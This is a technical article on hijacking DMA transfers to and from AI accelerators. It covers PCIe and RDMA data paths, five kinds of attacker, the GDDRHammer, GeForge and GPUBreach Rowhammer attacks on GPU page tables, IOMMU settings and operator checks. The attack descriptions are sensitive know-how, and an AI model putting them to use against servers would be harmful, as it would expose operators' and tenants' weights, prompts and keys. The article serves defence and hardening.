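# Hijacking of DMA transfers to and from AI accelerators, and its prevention with IOMMUs and secured RDMA

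## How accelerators move data without the processor, and who can hijack a transfer

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write a computer's memory without the processor copying the data. Disks, network cards and graphics processors (GPUs) all use it. The processor gives the device the data's location and length, does other work during the transfer, and is notified when it finishes. The accelerators that run artificial intelligence (AI) models, most of them GPUs, receive nearly all their data this way: model weights, users' prompts, and the intermediate results that one GPU passes to another.

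In older systems, a separate DMA controller copied the data, but the processor still started every transfer. Engineers later built the controller into the device so that the device could start transfers on its own. This is called bus mastering, and PT SWARM's *New dog, old tricks*, which describes an attack through an SD card reader, traces the security problem to this change. A bus-mastering device sets the memory address itself. It should use an address supplied by its driver, but whether it does depends on its circuits and firmware.

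The requests travel over PCI Express (PCIe), the packet-based link that joins processors, accelerators, network cards and disks inside a server. According to Xillybus, a maker of data-transfer logic for programmable chips, a read request holds a start address, a length and a tag. The host answers with one or more completion packets, which carry the data and repeat the tag so that the device can match replies to requests. A write request carries its data with it and gets no reply. Packets also carry a requester ID, the number of the device that made the request, according to *In-Network Memory Access* (2025), a study of the path between network cards and host memory. Ordinary PCIe packets are neither signed nor encrypted, and the receiver accepts the requester ID without verification unless hardware along the way checks it.

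The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) sits between the devices and main memory and checks each device's memory requests. The operating system gives each device a table of the addresses it may use. For every request, the IOMMU looks up the address in that device's table and replaces it with the physical address. It refuses the request if the table has no entry for the address, or if the request is a write and the entry does not permit writing. The address the device uses is called an I/O virtual address (IOVA) and is meaningful only within that device's table. *Thunderclap*, a 2019 study of these defences by Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, compares the IOMMU to the memory management unit that keeps one program out of another's memory. Designers first made IOMMUs to assign devices to virtual machines, and protection against hostile devices came later. A host can also set the IOMMU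 to passthrough mode, in which the host's own devices use physical addresses without translation and can reach all of memory.

### One batch, from a remote GPU to host memory

Suppose that two servers share one large language model, with the first half of its layers on one server and the second half on the other. What crosses between them is a block of activations, the numbers that one layer hands to the next. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give its size as

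S = B × T × d × s

where B is the number of text sequences in the batch, T the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each, d the count of numbers that represent one token, and s the bytes per number. With 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens, 4,096 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number, the batch comes to 134,217,728 bytes, or 128 MiB. The cluster network cards in the DGX B300, an eight-GPU server from NVIDIA, run at 800 gigabits a second and would deliver it in about 1.3 milliseconds. If each PCIe packet holds 256 bytes of data, a common setting, the delivery takes 524,288 write requests. A processor that wanted to inspect them would have to get through some 390 million a second.

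Remote direct memory access (RDMA) carries the batch between the servers. One computer reads or writes another's memory through their network cards, without involving the remote processor. A card that can do this is called an RNIC. Each endpoint of a connection is a queue pair, with one queue for sending and one for receiving. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026), which presents a tool for tracing such traffic, describes how a transfer starts. The program writes an entry that names the operation, the local and remote buffers and the size, then writes to a register on the card, called the doorbell, to announce new work. The card moves the data and posts an entry in a completion queue. Before the transfer, the owner of the memory must register it with its own card and receives a memory key, which the remote peer must present. RDMA runs over InfiniBand, a network made for it, or over Ethernet,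 where it is called RoCE.

Software has to prepare the memory before a device can transfer data. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), a guide for writers of device drivers, divides an ordinary transfer into six steps. A program asks its communication library to move some data. The library checks that the memory is ready and, if it is not, calls the kernel driver, the part of the device's software that runs with the operating system's privileges. The driver has the kernel translate the program's addresses into a list of physical pages and pin those pages, which means holding them in place. The driver then loads the list into the device's DMA engine, the library starts the transfer, and afterwards the library unpins the memory. Without pinning, the kernel might give a page to another program during the transfer, and the device would keep writing to that page.

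NVIDIA's own driver pins GPU memory, and it accepts the request only from the process that owns the memory. An older method relied on secret tokens, and anyone who knew them could map the memory without further checks. Pinning GPU memory can take milliseconds, which may be longer than our batch takes to cross the network. NVIDIA therefore advises programmers to leave memory pinned after a transfer, expecting the next one to reuse it. This saves time, but the device keeps access to memory it isn't currently using.

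On the sending server, the RNIC fetches the batch from its GPU. In *OpenRDMA* (2026), an RNIC design, the card translates the GPU address into a PCIe address it can reach, checks that the registration and key are still valid, and only then issues the PCIe read. It halts the request if the returned length differs from the requested length. Otherwise, it splits the data into network packets. The card performs all these checks itself, so corrupt firmware could skip them.

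On the receiving server, the RNIC writes the packets directly into GPU memory without passing through host memory, a method NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. It works because a PCIe device can expose its memory through an address window, called a base address register (BAR), and other devices can write to that window just as they write to main memory. Such a direct transfer between devices is called peer-to-peer. According to NVIDIA's guide, performance is best when only PCIe switches lie between the two devices. The guide also requires that all devices see the same physical addresses, so the IOMMU, which would otherwise check DMA transfers, "must be disabled or configured for pass-through translation".

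The batch has arrived, but NVIDIA warns that a program already running on the GPU may read old data, or a half-written batch, until the processor issues a new command. Such commands also travel by DMA, so their route to the GPU matters for security. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) traced that route in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*. Half of NVIDIA's driver runs inside the user's program and half runs in the kernel. The user half writes commands into a buffer, adds an entry with the buffer's address and length to a ring-shaped queue, and writes to the GPU's doorbell. The GPU then fetches the entry and reads the commands from the buffer. The kernel half sets up the memory, but the individual commands do not pass through it. Anyone who can alter the buffer after the commands are written and before the GPU fetches them can control what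 the GPU does next.

Page tables in the GPU's own memory confine the user's commands. They translate the addresses that a GPU program uses, and each entry records whether the page is in GPU memory or host memory. To access host memory, a GPU program must therefore get past the GPU's page tables and then the IOMMU.

Results return to the host the same way. The driver passes the address of a host buffer to the kernel's DMA interface. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, the Linux kernel's instructions for driver writers by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, explains that the interface returns a different address for the device to use, which the IOMMU translates into the physical one. Some of these mappings, such as those for command rings, last as long as the driver runs. Others serve a single transfer, and the driver should remove them as soon as it ends. The driver should also state which way the data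 will flow, since some IOMMUs can then block writes to a buffer the device should only read. The GPU's copy engine writes the results into the buffer, then writes an agreed value to an agreed address to signal that it has finished. The waiting program continues when it sees the value change.

### What counts as a hijack

In a DMA hijack, a transfer reaches memory, or carries data, that the memory's owner did not authorise. Examples include a network card reading the kernel's passwords, and a transfer that reaches the correct buffer with data that someone altered on the way. The literature mostly calls these DMA attacks. They are sometimes loosely called "bus hijacking", which is misleading because PCIe is a network of point-to-point links carrying packets, and an attacker can send a bad packet without seizing the network.

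*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) includes a case study of the part of an AI accelerator that accepts and decodes control requests. The study finds that unauthorised control of the DMA paths behind this part can expose or redirect model parameters, activations or outputs.

DMA attacks are older than AI accelerators. FireWire, a rival of USB that spread in the early 2000s, gave external devices DMA for speed, and attackers soon used it to copy a computer's whole memory and search the copy for passwords and disk encryption keys. Markettos and colleagues recount that attackers then used the same method over PCI, CardBus, PCIe and Thunderbolt. In 2012 Apple shipped macOS 10.8.2, the first system to turn on the IOMMU by default against malicious peripherals, and a large share of the attacks stopped working. Many people concluded that the IOMMU had solved the problem.

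### Five attackers

**A rogue device** must be connected to the PCIe network. Somebody may plug it in, a bad firmware update may compromise a legitimate device, or a part may be altered before it leaves the factory. Markettos and colleagues built theirs from a programmable chip, hid it in objects such as a docking station, and had it imitate a complete network card. Such a device can report any identity, which lets the attacker choose which driver handles it. On macOS, FreeBSD and Linux, with the IOMMU in use, theirs could read private network traffic and open a root shell (a command line with full control of the machine) within seconds. The weakness was mainly in which memory the operating systems let the device access. Vendors have since shipped fixes. Pen Test Partners, a security-testing firm, recommends disabling external ports that allow DMA, which is good advice for a data centre but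 doesn't prevent attacks through firmware or the supply chain.

**An accelerator's own user** can take it over from inside, with no special hardware. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with only permission to run ordinary programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. They used Rowhammer, a fault in which rapid access to one row of memory cells flips bits in the next row, to corrupt the page tables that confine each GPU program. They then stole secret keys from a cryptographic library running in another process, copied language-model weights, and reduced the accuracy of models from up to 80% to 0% by changing a single branch in a mathematics library. Finally, they gained root on the host by having the GPU write to host memory that the IOMMU allowed it to access and the driver trusted.

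The attack works only if the GPU memory's error-correcting code is off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rent out such GPUs with it off by default, since error correction can reduce speed by up to 10% and capacity by 6%. They did not attack the stacked memory of large server GPUs, on which nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer. The Hacker News (2026) reported two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which also reach host memory from the GPU. GeForge works only with the IOMMU disabled, so enabling the IOMMU stops that attack, though not every attack of this kind.

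**Someone on the link** needs physical access to the board, slot or cable to place a probe or relay in the path. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting model weights on small edge devices, assumes an attacker who can tap the memory bus and replay or reorder encrypted blocks. The IOMMU does little against an attacker on the link, because the copied packets had permitted addresses. The intended defence on PCIe is IDE, a standard for encrypting the link. Between servers, the equivalent is encrypted RDMA.

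**Host software** can misdirect transfers if the attacker has root on the host or controls the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. In *Tessera*, this attacker can rewrite the IOMMU's tables. Two research tools show what this access makes possible, though neither is an attack. Yan and colleagues altered NVIDIA's kernel driver so that writes to the GPU's doorbell landed first in an ordinary page of memory. At each write, they paused the program, read the full set of commands, and passed the write on. Baydamirli and Unat intercepted writes to the RNIC's doorbell in a similar way without changing the application, and the GPU and RNIC worked as before.

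That is debugging on a machine you own, but it is the central threat for a customer who distrusts the cloud operator. Confidential virtual machines exist to counter this threat, and the hardware is meant to protect their memory from the host's software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, describes the obvious way around this protection, which is for the hypervisor to have a device read or write a customer's private page. AMD's IOMMU therefore also checks a table of page ownership and blocks the transfer if the page is private.

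**A remote peer** needs only to get packets to the victim's RNIC. The receiving processor takes no part, so the RNIC alone decides whether to accept a request, based on the queue pair number, sequence number and memory key in the packet. Plain RoCE sends these unencrypted. A machine that learns or guesses them can forge a request that the RNIC will carry out as if it came from the true partner. The IOMMU can't distinguish this from a legitimate transfer, because the RNIC is using an address mapped for it.

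| Attacker | Foothold | What it can take | Defence meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue device | A port, a bad firmware update, or a tampered part from the supply chain | Passwords, keys, prompts and weights in host memory; root on the host | IOMMU; closed ports; proof of the device's identity |
| Accelerator's own user | Permission to run GPU programs, plus a flaw in the GPU | Other users' keys, weights and prompts in GPU memory; root on the host | GPU page tables; error-correcting memory; IOMMU; a driver that checks what the GPU writes |
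| Someone on the link | Physical access to board, slot or cable | Weights, prompts and keys in transit; the power to alter them; root if altered data reaches the kernel | IDE on PCIe; encrypted RDMA on the network |
| Host software | Root on the host, or control of the hypervisor | Weights, prompts and keys inside a customer's virtual machine (it has root on the host already) | Page-ownership checks outside the hypervisor's control; verified devices |
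| Remote peer | A route to the RNIC, plus stolen or guessed connection numbers and memory key | Weights, prompts and keys in registered memory; root if the kernel trusts that memory | Careful handling of memory keys; network isolation; authenticated and encrypted RDMA |

An attacker can use one kind of access to gain another. Lin and colleagues started as users of a GPU and gained root access, which would have let them reprogram the IOMMU.

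### Which devices in one server can start a transfer

In the DGX B300, for example, NVIDIA lists eight GPUs, eight ConnectX-8 RNICs for the cluster network, two BlueField-3 data processing units (DPUs, network cards with their own processors) for storage and management traffic, eight data drives, two boot drives and an ordinary Ethernet port. All 29 of these devices can start DMA. That count excludes the baseboard management controller (BMC), the small computer through which administrators switch the server on and repair it remotely.

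It is less certain whether the BMC can start DMA. In an NVIDIA reference design for servers with the same GPUs, management traffic to the BMC runs over SMBus, a slow link that carries messages and doesn't allow DMA to main memory. But many BMCs also have a PCIe connection to the host, often to act as a display adapter, and a BMC with this connection may well be able to start DMA. An administrator should look for the BMC in the server's list of PCIe devices and, if it is listed, assume it can start DMA until the hardware manual rules this out.

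NVLink, NVIDIA's own interconnect, also connects the GPUs to each other through two switch chips. Its traffic does not pass through the host's IOMMU, so rules about which GPU may reach which other GPU must be enforced separately on NVLink.

Who must be out of reach depends on how the owner uses the machine.

| Device | Starts DMA? | Single-user machine: must not reach | Shared cloud server: must not reach | Confidential virtual machine: must not reach |
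|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | Yes | Host memory outside the buffers mapped for them | The host, or another tenant's memory, GPUs and RNICs | Private memory of a machine that has not verified them |
| 8 RNICs | Yes, also at a remote computer's request | Memory that no program has registered | The host, or another tenant's memory and GPUs | Private memory, and protected GPU memory, without verification |
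| 2 DPUs | Yes | Memory outside current network and storage buffers | Any tenant's memory beyond the buffers it shares for that traffic | Private memory; they get shared buffers only |
| 10 drives | Yes | Memory outside current read and write buffers | Buffers of a tenant whose data they do not hold | Private memory; they get shared buffers only |
| Ethernet port | Yes | Memory outside its packet buffers | All tenants' memory | Private memory |
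| BMC | Possibly | Main memory, apart from any buffer set aside for it | All tenants' memory and GPUs | Private memory |

The single-user machine has no tenants to keep apart, but the boundary between the user's programs and the kernel still needs guarding, and Lin and colleagues crossed it. If the owner has followed NVIDIA's instructions for GPUDirect RDMA and put the IOMMU in passthrough mode, the machine depends on 29 devices and their firmware to stay within their buffers.

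If a cloud provider divides the server between two customers, giving each four GPUs and four RNICs, it must prevent each customer's eight devices from reaching the other's eight. That makes 128 forbidden routes, counting each direction separately and excluding routes to main memory, the drives or the DPUs. Many of these routes may bypass the IOMMU, because a PCIe switch can send a peer-to-peer request straight to its target. NVIDIA recommends this switch-only path for speed. The provider has to force such requests up to the IOMMU or block them in the switch.

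In the third arrangement, the customer runs a confidential virtual machine and no longer trusts the provider, so the host must also be excluded. By default, no device may access the virtual machine's private memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that data passes through staging buffers, which are shared pages that devices can reach, and the virtual machine copies it between these and its private pages. Our 128 MiB batch would need an extra copy each time it entered or left private memory. To avoid the copy, the virtual machine can verify a device's identity and firmware under the TDISP standard and then admit it to private memory. The GPU is the natural device to admit, and an RNIC that writes directly into the GPU's protected memory would need the same acceptance. The drives can stay outside if the virtual machine encrypts what it stores on them.

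## Turning on the IOMMU and checking that it works

Nearly every boundary between a device and main memory in the tables above depends on the IOMMU. Almost all current servers have one, but it protects memory only if the firmware and operating system set it to translate addresses. AI server makers often advise customers to leave translation off for the host's own devices. A server's boot log can therefore show an active IOMMU even when any GPU or network card in the server can read all of its memory.

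### One address, step by step

Suppose an RNIC sends a write request for the 48-bit I/O virtual address 0x0080806040A0 (0x marks a number in base 16). The host divides its memory into pages of 4 KB (4,096 bytes).

The IOMMU starts with the 16-bit requester ID in the packet. Eight bits identify the bus, five the device on that bus and three the function, since one card can present itself as several devices. Intel's IOMMU uses the bus number to find an entry in one table and the other eight bits to find an entry in a second table. AMD's uses all 16 bits as an index into a single table. In both cases, the final entry holds the physical address of this RNIC's page tables. If there is no valid entry, the IOMMU blocks the request without checking the address.

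The IOMMU then walks the page tables. Each table fills one 4 KB page and holds 512 eight-byte entries. Selecting one of 512 entries takes nine bits, so the IOMMU splits the address into four nine-bit indexes, one for each table level, with 12 bits left over.

| Bits of the address | Value here | Use | Memory behind one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 to 39 | 1 | Entry 1 of the top table gives the address of the next table | 512 GiB |
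| 38 to 30 | 2 | Entry 2 of that table gives the next | 1 GiB |
| 29 to 21 | 3 | Entry 3 gives the last table | 2 MiB |
| 20 to 12 | 4 | Entry 4 gives the physical page | 4 KiB |
| 11 to 0 | 160 | Position within the page, which stays the same | – |

The sum 1 × 2³⁹ + 2 × 2³⁰ + 3 × 2²¹ + 4 × 2¹² + 160 equals the original address, which confirms the split. If the last entry points to the physical page that begins at 0x3F5C27000, the write goes to 0x3F5C270A0.

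The IOMMU also checks permissions at each level. Every entry has a read bit and a write bit, and our write needs the write bit set at all four levels. If a required bit is not set, or an entry is empty, the IOMMU raises a fault. It then discards a write, or answers a read with an error, and records the requester ID, the address and the reason, which the kernel copies into its log. PCIe writes get no reply, so a transfer may appear to the device to have finished even though the IOMMU discarded the data.

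On an Intel machine, this walk takes six memory reads, two to find the device's tables and four to go through them, before the write can go ahead. Doing this for each of the 524,288 packets in our batch would be too slow for any server. The IOMMU therefore keeps recent translations in a cache, the IOTLB, and walks the tables only when the cache doesn't hold the translation it needs.

### Why page size matters

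The cache's hit rate depends largely on page size. With 4 KB pages, an 80 GiB buffer, roughly the whole memory of one NVIDIA H100 GPU, needs 80 × 2³⁰ / 2¹² = 20,971,520 mappings, and the last level of tables alone takes up 160 MiB. IOMMUs can also end the walk one level early and treat the entry there as a single 2 MB page. The same buffer then needs 40,960 mappings, which fit in 320 KiB.

The 128 MiB batch illustrates the effect on speed. At 800 gigabits a second, the RNIC crosses into a new 4 KB page every 41 nanoseconds. One read from main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, and the four reads of a walk must happen in sequence because each gives the address of the next. Without its cache, the IOMMU would need to run about ten walks at once to keep up. In practice it caches the upper levels too, so the load is lighter. With 2 MB pages, the RNIC reaches a new page only every 21 microseconds,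 and the whole batch needs 64 translations instead of 32,768.

Large pages are not always available. The kernel can use one only where 2 MB of physical memory lies in a single aligned block, and on a machine that has run for weeks the free memory may be fragmented. According to NVIDIA's *DGX Kernel Settings and Parameters*, the operating system on DGX servers also turns large pages off except where a program asks for them, so that programs don't take more memory than they need. If a programmer forgets to ask, a buffer may end up in 4 KB pages, which will make transfers slower if the host translates addresses.

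### Four settings

Linux effectively offers four settings. With the IOMMU off, devices use physical addresses and nothing checks their requests. In passthrough mode, requests from the host's own devices also go unchecked, but the IOMMU still handles interrupts and translates requests from devices assigned to virtual machines. The other two settings translate every request but differ in what happens when a driver ends a mapping.

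When a mapping ends, the kernel deletes its entry from the page table, but the IOTLB may still hold a copy. The kernel must then request that the IOMMU discard the copy, which is called invalidation. With strict invalidation, the kernel waits for the IOMMU to confirm the invalidation before it lets the memory be reused. With delayed invalidation, the kernel batches these requests and normally carries them out within about 10 milliseconds. Until then, the device can still access memory that its driver has released. Linux uses delayed invalidation by default on Intel and AMD processors, except for devices on external ports such as Thunderbolt, and strict invalidation by default on Arm.

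| Setting | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Nothing in speed, but the host can't safely assign devices to virtual machines |
| Passthrough | Forged interrupts, and stray transfers by devices assigned to virtual machines; nothing else | Almost nothing |
| Translation, delayed invalidation | Transfers to memory that the driver has not mapped, or gave up more than a few milliseconds ago | Table walks; mapping work for each buffer; limits on transfers between devices |
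| Translation, strict invalidation | Transfers to any memory that the driver has not mapped at that moment | The same, plus a wait each time a mapping ends |

Translation can slow ordinary network traffic considerably. ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, recommends passthrough for any host with a network card of 100 gigabits a second or more. ESnet's *Boot Settings (Grub)* (2025) reports that passthrough raised the throughput of parallel streams from 80 to 180 gigabits a second on machines without virtualisation, presumably compared with full translation. Intel (2024) gives the same advice for one of its network card families, saying that passthrough removes the overhead from the host's traffic while virtual machines keep the protection. For virtual machines, the IOMMU saves time. Lenovo Press explains that translation in hardware lets a virtual machine use a real device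 directly, so the host doesn't have to imitate one in software.

ESnet's figure does not apply directly to AI traffic. A conventional network driver may map and unmap a buffer for every packet, repeating the mapping and invalidation work each time. RDMA programs register their memory once and keep it registered, and NVIDIA advises doing the same with pinned GPU memory. For RDMA programs, the overhead comes mostly from IOTLB misses, which large pages reduce.

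Peer-to-peer transfer is a harder problem. On Linux without virtualisation, NVIDIA doesn't support copies between GPUs over PCIe while the IOMMU translates addresses. NVIDIA's *PCIe Multi-GPU systems*, a guide for its Triton inference server, recommends passthrough for this reason. AMD's Instinct data-centre accelerators avoid the restriction by copying to one another over a separate link called XGMI. Network cards still reach them over PCIe, though, and AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* warns that addressing limits may remain there. AMD also recommends passthrough for Instinct.

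An owner who needs both speed and checking could run the work in a virtual machine and assign the GPUs and RNICs to it, since the IOMMU translates for assigned devices even in passthrough mode. The devices then can't reach the host's memory, but they can still reach most of the virtual machine's own memory, because the host has to map it for them.

### Interrupts

A PCIe device also uses memory writes to interrupt the processor, rather than a dedicated wire. It writes a small value to a reserved range of addresses, and the hardware turns that write into an interrupt. A processor core then stops its current work and runs the routine assigned to that value.

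These writes do not go through the page tables described above. A device that can choose a write's address and value can therefore send any interrupt to any core, including interrupts that the processor reserves for errors or for starting other cores. In 2011, Rafal Wojtczuk and Joanna Rutkowska of Invisible Things Lab used forged interrupts to break out of a virtual machine on Intel hardware, even though the IOMMU was translating the device's memory requests correctly.

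Interrupt remapping prevents this. The operating system fills in a second table, in which each entry holds one permitted interrupt, the core that should receive it and the requester ID of the device that may send it. The device's write now carries only an index into this table. The IOMMU looks up the entry, checks the requester ID against it and, if it matches, delivers the interrupt specified there. Large servers need the feature anyway, because the older format has too few bits to address all their cores. Passthrough keeps interrupt remapping, which is one reason AMD prefers it to switching the IOMMU off.

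### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two attacks from 2026 weaken the case for passthrough, because they start from an ordinary program on a genuine GPU. Until recently, an owner could defend passthrough by saying that they had bought every device in the machine from a reputable maker.

Both use Rowhammer to corrupt the GPU's page tables, as GPUBreach does. Each entry in those tables holds a physical page number and a short field, the aperture, that selects GPU or host memory. Normally only the driver can write these entries. The attacker first looks for memory cells that flip under hammering, then allocates and frees memory until the driver places one of the attacker's page tables on such a cell. One flipped bit changes a page number so that the entry points to another page table. The attacking program can then write to that table as ordinary data and give itself any mapping. If it sets the aperture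 to host memory, the GPU sends normal PCIe reads and writes on its behalf. The attack requires a host that accepts whatever address the GPU sends, but it doesn't require a flaw in the host's kernel.

*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) tested 25 NVIDIA workstation cards for six hours each. Bits flipped on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards, from the 2020 Ampere generation, and on none of the eight cards from the newer Ada generation. The 16 vulnerable cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte of hammered memory, ranging from 233 to 4,051. An earlier method averaged 44 on the same cards.

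About 9.2% of the flips were usable by an attacker. The rest hit the wrong part of an entry or lay too close to the rows that cause them. At the average rate of 4.65 flips an hour, an attacker would find a usable one roughly every two and a half hours. Not counting that search, the attack took an average of 63.2 seconds to reach arbitrary host memory, over 100 trials on one machine. Hu and colleagues could then read and overwrite all of the host's memory, including a secret in another program. All the cards had Samsung memory, and the attack ran with error correction off, the default on these cards.

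*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, achieves the same end as GDDRHammer by corrupting an entry in the page directory, one level above the last-level page tables that GDDRHammer targets, and making it point to a complete forged page table. The researchers also showed that the problem isn't confined to expensive workstation cards. According to Tom's Hardware, they found 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, against 202 on an RTX A6000. The RTX 3060 demonstration ends with a root shell on the host, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

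NVIDIA advised Hu and colleagues to turn on error correction. This was enough at the time, since the code repairs any single flipped bit and the known attacks rarely flipped two bits close together. It is no longer enough, because *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hammer the chosen rows much harder, which produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000. The published figures for the same model are 18 for GeForge and 758 for GDDRHammer.

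At that density, two or three bits sometimes flip within one protected block. With three flips, the error-correcting code can repair the block wrongly without reporting an error. Two flips are detected, but the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which can use the corrupted entry before then. GPUThor gained elevated privileges on an RTX A6000 with error correction on. Failed attempts also do damage, because each uncorrectable error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, and GPUThor caused about one an hour.

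None of these attacks targets the stacked memory of large server GPUs. On workstation cards, error correction makes these attacks harder, and address translation limits what the attacker gets if they succeed.

### Did the attacks need the IOMMU off?

Press coverage was confusing about which attacks work with the IOMMU on. Tom's Hardware wrote that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", which is backwards, because a disabled IOMMU helps the attacker. Schneier on Security says, directly before its passage on GeForge, that one attack works with the IOMMU on. A reader could easily think this refers to GDDRHammer, but it is true only of GPUBreach, the third attack of that spring.

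The GeForge slides by Wan and colleagues list access to host memory with the condition "Without IOMMU". Hu and colleagues do not state how they set the IOMMU on their test machine for GDDRHammer. The GPUThor paper lists both attacks as demonstrations with the IOMMU disabled. It shares some authors with GPUBreach, a competing attack, so one might want other evidence, and GDDRHammer's result provides some. The attack reached all of the host's memory. With translation on, the IOMMU would treat the address that the attacker writes into the GPU's page table as an I/O virtual address, and would refuse it unless the driver had mapped it for the GPU. The test machine must therefore have had its IOMMU off or in passthrough mode.

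Passthrough therefore does not stop either attack. An administrator who follows advice to enable the IOMMU, and checks only that it is on, may still be vulnerable to both.

The same ambiguity explains why sources disagree about what servers normally do. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues assume a working IOMMU because all major vendors, including NVIDIA and AMD, recommend one. AMD's guide describes translation as the default in Linux but recommends passthrough for AMD's data-centre accelerators, and NVIDIA's DGX software selects passthrough automatically. The default also depends on the processor. Dolphin Interconnect Solutions' *Enabling and Disabling IOMMU / VT-d* notes that the firmware and the kernel must both enable the IOMMU. It lists the kernel setting as on by default for AMD processors, but as an option that the administrator sets for Intel ones. Many AI servers therefore run with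 the IOMMU on, but on a large share of them it probably doesn't check the GPUs at all.

GPUBreach got to root even with translation on, but it also needed a bug in the driver, where GDDRHammer and GeForge needed nothing further.

### Before the operating system starts

The operating system has to be running before it can set up the IOMMU. By then the firmware has started the processor, found the PCIe devices and allowed some of them, such as the boot drive or a network card, to use DMA. If the IOMMU is off during this time, a malicious device can read or change anything in memory, including the kernel as it loads. Turning on translation afterwards doesn't undo the damage, because the IOMMU checks only new DMA requests, not what is already in memory.

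Firmware can close the gap by setting up the IOMMU itself before it lets any device start a transfer. It then sets a flag for the operating system, which may show the user that DMA protection is on. If the firmware sets the flag without setting up the IOMMU, the operating system may report protection that isn't there.

In December 2025 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported that the firmware on a range of motherboards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI showed DMA protection as active but failed to initialise the IOMMU during early boot. Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games discovered the flaws. Games companies have a reason to look for such flaws, because some players cheat with PCIe cards that read a game's memory. To exploit the flaws, an attacker has to fit a malicious card into the machine. The manufacturers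 issued firmware updates.

The affected boards are mainly for desktops and workstations, and the disclosure is not evidence that AI server firmware has the same fault. But workstation boards often carry the cards that GDDRHammer attacked. A data centre should also consider supply-chain tampering, where the malicious card is in place before the owner first switches on the server.

A second gap can open at the handover if the firmware removes its IOMMU settings before the kernel has made new ones. For this case, Linux has an option that switches off bus mastering on the PCIe bridges at the handover, which cuts off the devices behind them until the kernel is ready. Some devices don't tolerate the interruption, so it is safer to try the option on one machine first.

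### Checks for an operator

A server in passthrough mode runs fast, all its devices work and its log contains no faults, so an operator has to check for passthrough mode deliberately. Some of the usual tests prove less than they seem to.

NVIDIA's *PCIe Multi-GPU systems* describes how to search the boot log for messages about the IOMMU and then for signs of passthrough. The absence of messages is taken to mean that the IOMMU is off. NVIDIA wrote the test for people who want passthrough, so an operator who wants protection should look for the opposite result. Messages don't prove that the IOMMU is on, because on Intel machines the kernel may log the firmware's description of it without turning it on. Dolphin Interconnect Solutions suggests looking in a system directory that is empty if the IOMMU is off. That is more reliable, but entries in the directory don't show whether the IOMMU is translating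 addresses.

The most useful check in Linux is to read the setting of each device's IOMMU group, the smallest set of devices that the IOMMU can separate from the rest. The kernel shows this setting as one word per group. It should be checked for every GPU and RNIC, because the kernel can translate addresses for one group and not for another.

| Check | Healthy result | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
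| List `/sys/class/iommu/` | At least one entry | An empty directory: the firmware or the kernel has the IOMMU off |
| Read `/proc/cmdline`, the options the kernel started with | No `iommu=pt` | The option is there: passthrough for the host's devices |
| Read the `type` file of each group in `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups/` | `DMA` (strict) or `DMA-FQ` (delayed) | `identity`: that group uses physical addresses |
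| Search the boot log for interrupt remapping | A line that reports it as enabled | No such line; Linux may also refuse to assign devices to virtual machines |
| On a test machine, have a programmable card request an unmapped address | An error for the card, and a fault in the log with its ID and the address | The card receives data and the log stays empty |
| Repeat that request while the machine boots | The card gets nothing | The card reads memory, whatever the firmware reports |
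| Copy a known pattern between each pair of GPUs, and from each RNIC to its GPU | The pattern arrives intact | An error, a hang or altered data: the transfer doesn't work under translation |

Of these checks, only the requests from a programmable card test the protection itself. The others read what the software reports about its own settings, and the motherboard flaws of 2025 showed that such reports can be wrong. Few operators will want to test every server this way, but one machine of each model and firmware version is a reasonable sample. For the rest, they can compare the firmware version with the manufacturer's security notices.

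Faults in a production server's log also deserve attention. A single fault just after a driver update is usually caused by a bug that makes the driver remove a mapping too early. Repeated faults from one device at addresses its driver never mapped are less likely to have an innocent cause, and the operator should take that device out of service until someone has examined it.

Operators should repeat the checks after every update, because updates can restore the old setting. On NVIDIA's DGX systems, a separate package called `nv-iommu-pt` adds the passthrough option through its own configuration file. If an administrator deletes the option from the main boot file but overlooks this one, the server will be back in passthrough mode after the next restart.

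## Separating devices that share a server

An IOMMU can block only the requests that reach it, and transfers between two devices under the same PCIe switch may bypass it. In a server shared by two customers, one customer's GPU could then read the other's model weights even if every IOMMU table were correct, and the fault log would stay empty.

### How requests bypass the IOMMU

A PCIe switch has one upstream port towards the processor and several downstream ports, each leading to a device. When the server starts, the firmware gives each device's BAR a range of physical addresses and records in each downstream port which ranges lie behind it. The switch compares the address of every memory request with these ranges. If the address lies in one of them, the switch sends the request straight down to the device with that range. It sends all other requests up to the IOMMU.

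This comparison happens before translation, so an I/O virtual address can match a physical range by accident. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* gives the example of a network card assigned to a virtual machine. The card writes to an address in its IOMMU table, but the same number is the physical address of the host's disk controller, so the switch may deliver the write there. A hostile device could choose such an address on purpose. On an AI server, the target might be another GPU's memory or an RNIC's doorbell.

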